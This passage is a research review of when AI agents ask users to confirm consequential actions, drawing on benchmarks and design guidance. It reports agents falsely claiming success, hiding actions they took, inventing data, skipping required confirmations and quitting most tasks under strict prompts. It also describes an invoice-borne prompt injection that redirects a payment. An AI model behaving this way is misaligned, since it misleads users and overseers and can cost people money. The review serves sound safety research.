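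When a system can't exactly reverse an action, it may still be able to compensate for it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, though the recipient has still received the notification. The paper's design for an agent interface shows the user which steps the software can restore and marks the effects it can't, so that users don't expect an "undo" button to reverse everything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes in the outside world, which it can only sometimes reverse.

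Undoing an action can also do new damage. In tests with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy could erase work that someone else had added since the agent's change. Deleting a table the agent had created could also remove a row another user had since added. A long undo period gives the user more time to notice an error, but also lets other people build more on the result.

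Few systems offer reliable ways to reverse an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

Waghmare and Sufi sort software functions into five classes by how far someone can reverse their effects, and their default policy requires approval for the three least reversible classes. They applied this policy to recorded agent runs, together with a check for actions that might leak data. In 1,209 runs without an attack, this would have produced 1,904 approval requests, no fewer than the 1,895 from a simpler rule based on whether a function reads or writes data. The choice of class for each function was also uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of these ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 matched the original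 ones.

### Looking beyond the next turn

The calculations so far choose the best response to one uncertain interpretation. Partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, which Jason Williams and Steve Young applied to dialogue in work published in 2007, add planning over the rest of the conversation. The process is "partially observable" because the system receives only the recogniser's output and can't directly observe the user's goal. It therefore keeps a probability for every possible goal and updates them all after each turn. If two unclear replies each double the odds of "Boston" over "Austin", and their errors are independent, even odds become four to one. The system then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining turns, so it may ask a question now to prevent a long repair later. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical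 Spoken Dialogue Systems*, explain that exact solutions are computationally intractable, so working systems need approximations. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that the method helped in toy systems but was difficult to apply directly to real ones.

Researchers have since used similar reasoning to decide when a language-model agent should ask for missing information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate how much an answer would improve the agent's expected result:

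value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and acts if no question is worth its cost. A question has no value if every likely answer would lead to the same action. The money formula is a special case, in which a confirmation is worth (1 − p) × d × L.

To apply this, Dong and colleagues have a language model list what the user might want and give each possibility a probability. The model then simulates answers to several questions and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. They compared this with asking until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed threshold. One test mixed an animal-guessing game, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. With a small penalty per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with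 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across that test, a flight-choice task and a shopping task, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

This is direct evidence that a single threshold does badly when stakes vary. But the tests rewarded correct choices and did not involve losses, such as money spent on a non-refundable purchase. The agent also asked about preferences instead of checking a specific action before taking it.

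*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) adds irreversible errors to the calculation. It describes a separate controller, trained by restarting tasks from the same point and trying each available action. For a new task, the controller predicts each action's chance of success, how much interaction it will require and its risk of a critical error, then picks the action with the best combined score. The paper also shows that trying each action only once can produce the wrong ranking, because the results vary by chance. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a critical error relative to an extra question.

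### Rules of thumb for voice designers

Published guidance for voice applications mostly turns these trade-offs into simple rules. Google describes explicit confirmation of an action as rare and reserves it for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a user's data or completing a transaction. It also recommends explicitly confirming details where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as names, addresses and messages. A command such as "stop" needs no confirmation, because the result shows at once that the system understood.

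The reasons for these rules match the terms of the cost formula. In a later version of the same guidance, Google says a system should read out the exact text of a message before sending it, because the user can't correct it afterwards. If the system sent the wrong text, the user might find out only when the recipient mentioned it.

Amazon recommends that Alexa ask for explicit confirmation when a mistake could make the customer lose money or progress. In Amazon's checkout example, Alexa gives the number of items, the total price and the name of the shop, then asks whether to place the order. The customer can catch a wrong total, but Alexa doesn't name the items, so the customer could easily approve the wrong one if the price is plausible.

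Mycroft AI's *Confirmations*, a guide for an open-source voice assistant, recommends implicit confirmation for most requests. When a user adds bananas to a shopping list, the guide recommends replying "Adding bananas" rather than "done", because "done" would hide a mistake. It advises against asking users to confirm an alarm, but recommends asking before cancelling a meeting that took several steps to set up.

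The money formula only partly supports that last reason. If setting up the meeting again takes a minute, the loss is about 33 cents at $20 an hour. With a ten-second question and a catch rate of 50%, the assistant should ask only if it is less than about 67% sure. The stronger reason, which Mycroft AI also mentions, is that cancelling the wrong meeting could have serious consequences.

Nuance warns that unnecessary confirmations can double the length of an interaction, and recommends confirming related details together. It also suggests using confirmation to check that users haven't changed their minds. A system can recognise every word correctly and still be about to do something the user no longer wants, so high confidence that it heard correctly is not enough reason to skip confirmation.

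Rules based on whether an action is reversible are easy to apply because the designer doesn't have to estimate p or L. They work well for a $400 ticket, where the calculated threshold is so high that the agent should almost always ask. They are less accurate for small purchases. A non-refundable $1 song is as irreversible as the ticket, but with the same illustrative inputs, the agent should ask only if it is less than about 89% sure that the user wants it.

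## Which errors by a language-model agent can a confirmation catch?

Most mistakes by telephone systems came from mishearing the caller, and a caller who heard the wrong day read back could correct it. An agent that works from typed requests makes its mistakes later, when it interprets the request, fills in the arguments of a tool call, relies on what it reads on a web page, or reports what it has done. A confirmation can catch some of these mistakes. Which ones it can catch depends partly on whether the model writes the confirmation or other software generates it from the tool call.

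### One flight and two summaries

Suppose that on Monday 2 March a user types, "Book me a flight from Boston to San Jose next Friday, under $500." The user wants to fly to San Jose, California, on 13 March. The agent prepares a call to a booking function for a non-refundable $412 flight to San José, Costa Rica, on 6 March.

The model might then write, "I've found a flight to San Jose next Friday for $412. Shall I book it?" The model that misread the request also wrote this message, so the message contains the same mistake. The user will probably still say yes, because the message repeats their own words and looks right. It also leaves out the fare condition, which might have made the user refuse.

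Ordinary software can instead put the arguments of the pending tool call into a fixed template: "Boston to San José, Costa Rica. Friday 6 March. Non-refundable. $412." The user can see the wrong country, the wrong date and the fare condition. The software must run exactly the call it displayed, or the agent could change an argument after the user approved it.

Neither summary would show the user that the agent chose poorly. If a refundable seat on the same flight costs $440, the second summary is still accurate but doesn't mention the better option. To show that the agent chose poorly, the confirmation would have to include the alternatives it passed over.

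| What went wrong | Summary written by the model | Summary generated from the call |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong San Jose | Hidden if the model repeats "San Jose" | Visible |
| The agent added a bag nobody asked for | Visible only if the model mentions it | Visible if the bag is an argument |
| A website wrongly listed the fare as refundable | Repeats the false condition | Repeats it, unless the software asks the airline |
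| A planted instruction changed who gets the money | May still name the right recipient | Visible if the user knows the right recipient |
| The agent overlooked a better fare | Hidden unless the model compares fares | Hidden |
| The booking fails, but the agent reports success | Has not happened yet | Has not happened yet |

Some tool calls contain too little information to summarise. A booking call may contain only an offer number, so the software has to look up the route and conditions. An agent that operates a web browser may produce only clicks and keystrokes. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send passwords to two colleagues. It tried to switch from its chat with Mike Chen to one with Mark Johnson, failed, assumed it had succeeded, and sent Mark's password to Mike. A summary of that last action would include the message but not the recipient,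 which the software would have to read from the open chat window.

### Ambiguous requests and invented details

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a request is unclear in *AM-Bench*. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and removed information about the goal, context or constraints or made it vague. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tool calls), for 20,160 runs in total.

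When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points, a failure that a user would usually notice. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. The agents finished the work but broke rules that the user had stated vaguely or not at all. A traveller who forgets to say that they need a refundable ticket is in a similar position, although these tasks were not bookings.

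Huang and colleagues also estimated that full answers to the agents' own requests for clarification would have let the agents finish some of the unfinished tasks, but most of the constraint violations would have remained. A confirmation generated from the tool call has an advantage over these requests because it can display "non-refundable" even if the agent never realised that refunds mattered.

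An agent can also invent a detail. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company's shares to a watchlist without naming the company, and the agent adds Apple. When the user later names Zeta Corp, the agent adds it but leaves Apple on the list. A confirmation reading "Add Apple" would have exposed the mistake, because the user had never mentioned Apple. Users would find it harder to spot a plausible invented detail, such as an economy seat. The paper's remedy is to train the model to ask for the missing name.

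Clarifying questions do not remove the need for a later check, and may make users less careful about it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people plans for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or arranging a dinner. Some plans broke a requirement stated in the instructions. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. This group accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the fault was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. A traveller who has just told an agent to book a morning flight might therefore be less likely to notice that the flight is on the wrong date.

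### Wrong prices and conditions

An agent can understand a request correctly and still act on false information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks where the agent had to investigate before taking a consequential action. The agents were good at judging an action from a fixed description, but did worse when they had to gather the evidence themselves, often because they acted too early. Some went ahead even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. A conflicting claim from the person making the request affected the agents more than missing evidence alone.

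Sometimes the agent's information has no source. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails. They made up either the missing value or an excuse for not giving it in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. They did so far less often when the tool's response clearly signalled the failure. Adding one prompt sentence that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold.

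A confirmation offers little protection against errors in facts that the user doesn't already know. Users know which city they want, but they usually have to look up a fare condition. In a pilot for their experiment, Zheng and colleagues had 21 people review plans containing different kinds of mistake. Six identified the plan that broke a stated requirement, but only one identified the plan that contradicted its supporting source. The pilot was small, but it suggests that software should check facts where it can. The software could fetch the fare and its conditions from the airline just before asking the user to confirm, and cancel the purchase if the final price differs from the approved one.

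### Instructions planted in a web page

In an indirect prompt injection attack, a web page or document contains text written to redirect an agent. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice contains an instruction to transfer the money to account C, and the agent prepares a payment to C.

A model-written summary is a poor defence, because the planted text could also include an instruction to describe the payment as going to B. A summary generated from the call would show C, but this helps only if the user can tell the accounts apart, and few people would recognise a supplier's account number. The user would have a better chance of catching the error if the confirmation added, "This account number came from the invoice, not from you."

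Yan and colleagues built a controller that makes the same distinction automatically. Just before an action runs, it separates trusted information, such as the user's request and the operator's policy, from anything the agent has read elsewhere. The amount may come from the invoice, but the user must have authorised the recipient. The controller then compares the proposed payment with an alternative, such as refusing or paying B, and chooses the one with the higher estimated value. It learns these values from past outcomes. On four kinds of security task, no existing defence both stopped more harmful actions and let more legitimate work through.

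This method seems harder to apply when the user lets the agent choose the recipient. Someone who asks for "the cheapest flight" expects the agent to find a seller on the web, so an honest seller's details and a fraudster's would both come from an outside source.

### False reports of success

An agent may also misreport what happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks* describes a tour-booking agent that clicked "Pay" and reported seeing a message that the payment was complete.

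This 2026 paper's record of the run contains no such message. The agent then created calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely report success, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families. In one, an agent told a customer that it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones. These false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.

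In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was only 3% of failures. Independent checking may explain the difference, but Advani studied only one area where it was possible.

Asking the user to confirm an action beforehand cannot catch a false report of its outcome. The user needs a receipt, which software, not the model, should generate from the airline's booking record. A website's success message may not be enough. In a test described in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

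Users may not find these errors by themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, including agents misrepresenting what they had done. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

### Mishearing in voice agents

Agents that take spoken requests can still mishear the user, as telephone systems did. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compared text and voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks. A text agent using GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The voice agents often failed to identify the customer because they got a name or email address wrong, even when the caller spelled it out. Mishearing explains only part of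 the gap, since reasoning errors were at least as common as transcription errors in the failures the researchers examined.

In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested agents on 200 short calls, most of which required recording a single detail exactly. A text agent got all 200 right. Voice agents succeeded in all three versions of a call (quiet, noisy and interrupted) for only 14–41% of tasks. They did best on dates (60%) and worst on names of medicines (2%).

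When agents read back a detail they had recorded wrongly, they ended up with the right one only 24–37% of the time, even though the simulated caller always corrected mistakes and spelled accurately. Agents often kept the wrong value or replaced it with another wrong one. As with TOOT, the system could fail to understand the caller's correction.

In ordinary calls, a fixed procedure of asking for a detail, spelling it or reading it back, correcting it and confirming it raised success by 15–37 percentage points and added 21–28 seconds. At $20 an hour, 28 seconds of the caller's time is worth about 16 cents. Even with the smallest gain, the procedure is worthwhile if a wrong detail costs the caller more than about a dollar.

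A voice agent can also make errors when it speaks the confirmation. If it stores one booking code and reads out another, the caller may approve a code that the system doesn't have. Ray and Barres found clear faults, such as mispronounced or missing words, in 2–4% of the agents' utterances. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whether a voice agent pronounces codes, dates and amounts correctly, as well as whether it completes the task.

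### How rarely models check their understanding

Language models have tended to answer without first checking what the user means. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 300 conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. At each of the first person's turns, a model wrote its own reply to the conversation so far. The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

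Training on people's preferences between answers may have contributed. In one open model, this training reduced follow-up questions from 20% to 16% of messages, while clarifying questions stayed below 1%.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied real conversations with chatbots. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6%. Human assistants in a comparison dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the low figure doesn't by itself prove that the models asked too little. Users corrected misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3% with human assistants, which is a better sign of trouble, although the tasks differed.

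Failures also came in runs, as they had in telephone systems. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the user's previous turn had also dealt with one.

The same researchers built a test from 1,740 real requests. Models from 2024 and early 2025 responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but to only 2% of those that called for a clarifying or follow-up question. Another model had sorted the requests by predicting how users would continue, so it may have misjudged whether some of them needed a question.

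People disagree about when to ask for clarification. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, showed three people 90 moments from a drawing game and had them decide whether to ask for clarification. One did so in 36% of cases and another in 85%. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that developers can't simply train a model to ask whenever a person would. They can avoid this problem for consequential actions by requiring confirmation before every one, whether or not the model is uncertain.

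Newer systems have similar weaknesses. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that research a question and write a report. Most often, the agents did not recognise that key information was missing. When they did recognise it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that the AI partner often failed to clarify even when asked, and failed to update its assumptions after a correction. A user who replies "No, California" to a confirmation has therefore not yet changed the booking. The software should generate a new summary from the revised call and ask again.

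### Can the model supply a probability?

Applying the cost rule requires the probability that an action is right, which a tool call normally doesn't include. A developer could ask the model to estimate it, but agents' judgements of their own work give little reason to trust the estimate.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested agents on websites that the researchers had altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared the task complete in 99–100% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in about 65% of runs, and 55% and 58% of those declarations, respectively, were wrong. Because the alterations made failure more likely, these are not error rates for ordinary use. The agents also gave yes-or-no judgements after the work, whereas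 the cost rule needs a probability beforehand.

Comparing how often voice agents check wrong and correct details is another way to measure whether they act on doubt. One configuration of OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 initially recorded 69% of details wrongly. Ray and Barres report that it checked 66% of the wrong details and 50% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 60% of the details it left unchecked were wrong, only slightly below the overall 69%, so its decision not to check was poor evidence that a detail was right.

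A second model does not reliably detect when an agent has failed at its task. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at distinguishing false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on the words in conversations with known outcomes scored 0.83 on new tasks. That score measures only how well the classifier ranks conversations, so a developer would still have to convert the classifier's output into probabilities and check them against outcomes.

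It is safer to estimate the probability that an action is right from a record of how often similar actions were right, much as Bohus used the recogniser's past accuracy for each value. In the earlier restaurant example, the agent should ask for confirmation when this probability is below 0.94. About 49 correct bookings in a row would show with 95% confidence that the agent is above that threshold. The record has to come from the restaurants' bookings, because the agent's own reports may be false, and it becomes less useful when the model, the website or the kind of request changes.

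### Automatic checks before execution

Software can test a tool call before anyone sees it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on 9,930 typed computer commands, four-fifths of them deliberately invalid. The checker tested whether each command had valid syntax, whether the program existed and whether it accepted the options given. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. The first two tests alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms.

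The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most commands are valid. If 50 of 1,000 commands were invalid, the full checker would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 valid ones, so two out of three warnings would be false. Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when it fails one of the exact tests, and issuing a warning when an option looks doubtful.

How an agent specifies an action also affects whether software can catch a mistake. When Althoubi shifted a file by one line, edits that used line numbers changed the wrong text in 99.1% of cases without producing an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either worked or failed visibly. A booking agent could similarly book the wrong flight if its call specifies "the third result" and the list changes before the call runs. A call that specifies the flight number, date and price would fail instead of booking a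 different flight.

These checks can pass an action that the user does not want. For the San Jose booking, software could verify that the airport exists, the flight has a free seat and the price is below $500. The flight to Costa Rica would pass all three checks, and so would a flight on either Friday.

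## Do language-model agents ask before consequential actions?

A confirmation generated from the tool call can show a user that the flight goes to Costa Rica, but only if the agent asks before it books. Developers can train the model to ask, or put an instruction to ask in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the conversation. They can also make the software that runs the tool calls block a purchase until it has recorded a yes from the user.

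A model may fail to ask before acting, even if it was instructed or trained to. It can't skip a confirmation step enforced by the software around it, but someone has to decide which actions require that step, and requiring it for too many will interrupt the user over trivial ones.

### Instructions in the prompt

OpenAI instructed Operator, the web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask for a final confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, an appointment or a message. Operator was not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. Simon Willison reproduced the instruction in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* after Johann Rehberger extracted it from the product.

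*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of agents that work under written rules. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has functions for looking up and changing shop orders or airline bookings. The company policy in the agent's prompt requires it to list the details of a change and get a "yes" before making it.

The scoring can miss a skipped confirmation because software compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. If a customer wants to return a lamp and the agent processes the return without asking for confirmation, the database looks the same as if the agent had asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A missing confirmation lowers the score only when asking would have prevented a wrong change.

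Later versions extended the test to other kinds of work. *τ²-Bench* (2025) has a telecoms section and lets the customer make changes as well as the agent. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a banking section where the agent has to find the rules, and some of its own tools, in 698 documents. In the *τ²-Bench* leaderboard runs that Advani analysed, from models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, agents succeeded in 78% of airline conversations, 78% of retail ones and 89% of telecoms ones. Those scores are also based on the final state, so they don't show in how many of the successful conversations the agent asked first.

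Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined how agents reached the right result in the original test. They ran three models four times on each task, then had GPT-5 compare every conversation with the policy and the record of tool calls.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks completed | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail tasks completed without a violation | 58% | 27% | 16% |
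| Airline tasks completed | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline tasks completed without a violation | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. Many violations, such as misquoted rules and invented prices, had nothing to do with confirmation. Skipped confirmations fall within a narrower category, actions that broke the company's rules. GPT-5 took such actions in 9% of retail conversations and 16% of airline ones, and Mistral-Large-3 in 50% and 64%. These figures also include changes that the customer was not entitled to, so missing confirmations can account for only part of them. GPT-5's judgements were fairly reliable; the researchers agreed with 89% of a random sample of 150.

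GPT-5 also made the opposite mistake. It repeatedly obtained the customer's confirmation and promised to make the change, but never issued the tool call. The simulated customer also sometimes ended the conversation in the same message as its "yes", before the agent could act.

Some benchmarks directly test whether agents follow procedure. *CXBench* (2026) scores this separately from the outcome in customer-service work for regulated industries. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) gives web agents policies such as asking the user for confirmation or never deleting a record. It illustrates the second policy with an agent that broke it by deleting a user from a database.

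An agent may also skip a required step when the user is in a hurry. The voice agents in *VAmoS Bench* (2026) were instructed to offer to freeze a lost or stolen bank card before replacing it. The agents handled 13 of 33 calls correctly when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, and 1 of 33 when the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze. The first result is more worrying, because a caller who has already refused a freeze loses little by not hearing the offer. Although an offer is not a confirmation, a customer who says "just book it" could plausibly talk an agent out of a final confirmation in the same way.

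The wording of an instruction can make a large difference. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios with vague requests and tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. One prompt didn't mention stopping, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the strictest required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. A separate model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

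| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, may quit | Safety, must quit if unsure | Tasks quit under the strictest prompt | Change in helpfulness under the strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 19% | +0.06 |
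| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% | +0.03 |

Across all 12 models, permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17, and the strict instruction raised it by 0.40 while lowering helpfulness by only 0.03. Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

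That is plausible for these scenarios, which the researchers chose because each contained a hazard. The study therefore can't show how often the same prompt would make an agent give up on an ordinary request. An agent can rarely rule out every bad consequence of a purchase, so one that followed the strict instruction literally would buy very little. Quitting also ends the task, whereas an agent that asks for confirmation can continue if the user says yes.

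### Checking each action against the rules

A developer can have a model check every proposed action before it runs. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest set-up, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In another, the same model planned each step and then checked the resulting action for general mistakes. In the most elaborate, the checking prompt also included the company's rules. When the check rejected an action, the model received the reason and tried again.

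An audit program then checked for three kinds of violation: changing an account before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without first summarizing it and getting an explicit yes, and making up information such as a customer number. A task counted as safely completed only if the conversation contained none of these.

| Tasks completed (safely completed) | No check | General check | Check with company rules |
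|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Checking made little difference to how many tasks the agents completed, and safe completions remained rare. The largest increase in safe completions was from 1 to 8 in 150 conversations, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. With checking, the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

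Agents invented information far more often than they made irreversible transactions without confirmation. GPT-OSS-20B invented information in 94% of its retail conversations. In one, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the task counted as a success. Irreversible transactions without confirmation occurred in 10.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's airline conversations and 20.7% of GLM-4-9B's, but in under 1% of retail conversations for both models. Even a perfect check for confirmations would have left most of the conversations overall unsafe.

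The checks stopped 94% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail, but the model usually failed to find a permitted alternative. A single violation that got through also made the whole conversation unsafe. In one successful case, the check blocked a flight change because the agent hadn't verified the customer's identity. The agent apologised, asked for the missing details and finished the task safely.

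After three rejections in one turn, the software ran the last proposal anyway, so this set-up was not a true gate. That happened in only 28 of 1,980 checked conversations. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had ended those conversations instead, only one successful task was lost. The two models in this experiment completed at most 29% of tasks in any set-up, so stronger models might make better use of the checker's objections.

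### Training a model to hold back

OpenAI used other safeguards besides Operator's prompt. Its *Operator System Card*, a January 2025 safety report on the agent, lists refusals of high-risk tasks, confirmation prompts before critical actions and active monitoring. In May 2025 the company replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, and trained the new version with additional data meant to teach it when to confirm and when to refuse. OpenAI listed confirmation as a defence against both the agent's mistakes and instructions planted in web pages.

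Training can cover cases that are hard to list in a prompt. A "Continue" button may open the next page on one website and place the order on another, and a model can learn the difference from examples. But training only makes the right behaviour more likely, so the developer has to measure how often the agent asks before critical actions. The developer also has to measure how often it stops to ask unnecessarily, because an agent that asked before every click would score 100% on the first measure.

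*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to act and when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent had everything it needed and was supposed to act. In the other, a single change to the request, the environment or the tools gave it a reason to stop, such as an ambiguous instruction, a high-stakes action or conflicting evidence. To pass this version, the agent had to refuse or ask for clarification without having already taken the critical action. An agent that always acted or always stopped would pass no pairs.

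They tested 17 models available by spring 2026. The table gives results for six of them and averages for all 17. The last two columns count only pairs in which the model handled the ordinary version correctly, so they indicate whether the model held back from something it was able to do.

| Model | Passed both versions, all tasks | Held back when the action was ambiguous | Held back when the stakes were high |
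|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 67% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 64% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 50% | 10% |
| Average of all 17 | 46% | 48% | 52% |

On average, the models went ahead, or stopped without explaining why, in about half of the ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Differences between individual models are less certain because each kind of task had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each task once.

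The models were no more careful when they could do damage. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

The agent went ahead without objecting in 20% of the attempts in which it should have stopped. In another 18%, it took no critical action but never refused or asked a question, which does no direct damage but may leave the user waiting. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed not to have taken it. This failure was more common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, occurring in 10.1% and 8.6% of the tasks that involved changing something.

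When given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing reservation before pointing out the contradiction. If an agent asks about the new flight only after cancelling the old one, the user can no longer choose to keep it. A useful confirmation would cover both the cancellation and the new booking before the agent did either.

Among tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the warning in a tool's output, so giving the model more information would not have prevented most of these failures.

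Stopping too readily was the less common error. The models passed 81% of the tasks in which they should have acted, compared with 59% of those in which they should have stopped. Some of the 19% they failed must have been tasks they couldn't do, so the share of needless stops is lower than that. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79%) than at acting (77%). Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, passing 92% of the tasks that called for acting and 44% of those that called for stopping.

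Newer models were not always better at stopping. Between generations, Claude models improved at stopping by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 series and DeepSeek became better at acting but worse at stopping. A developer who switches to a newer model therefore can't assume it will ask as often as the old one did.

Liu and colleagues accepted either a refusal or a confirmation question, so these results don't measure how often agents ask for confirmation. Someone who wants to pay a large but legitimate bill would much rather be asked to confirm it than be refused.

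### A gate in the software

With a gate, the model can propose a purchase but can't complete it alone. Microsoft built one into Magentic-UI, a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, call it an action guard. It works as follows:

1. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is.
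2. When an agent proposes an action, the guard checks its label before the action runs.
3. If the label is "never", the action runs. If it is "always", the user has to approve or reject it.
4. If the label is "maybe", a language model with its own instructions judges whether the action needs approval. The guard then either runs the action or asks the user.

The "maybe" group covers actions such as pressing a "Continue" button, whose effect depends on the page. Protection for these actions again depends on a model's judgement, although this model is separate from the agent that proposes the action. Even if it missed only 2% of purchases, someone whose agent bought something every week would have about one purchase a year go through without being asked to confirm it.

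A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the agent specific functions instead of a browser. Calling a function that buys a ticket is always consequential, so the software can require the user's confirmation every time without relying on a model to predict what a click will do. This works only where the seller offers such a function.

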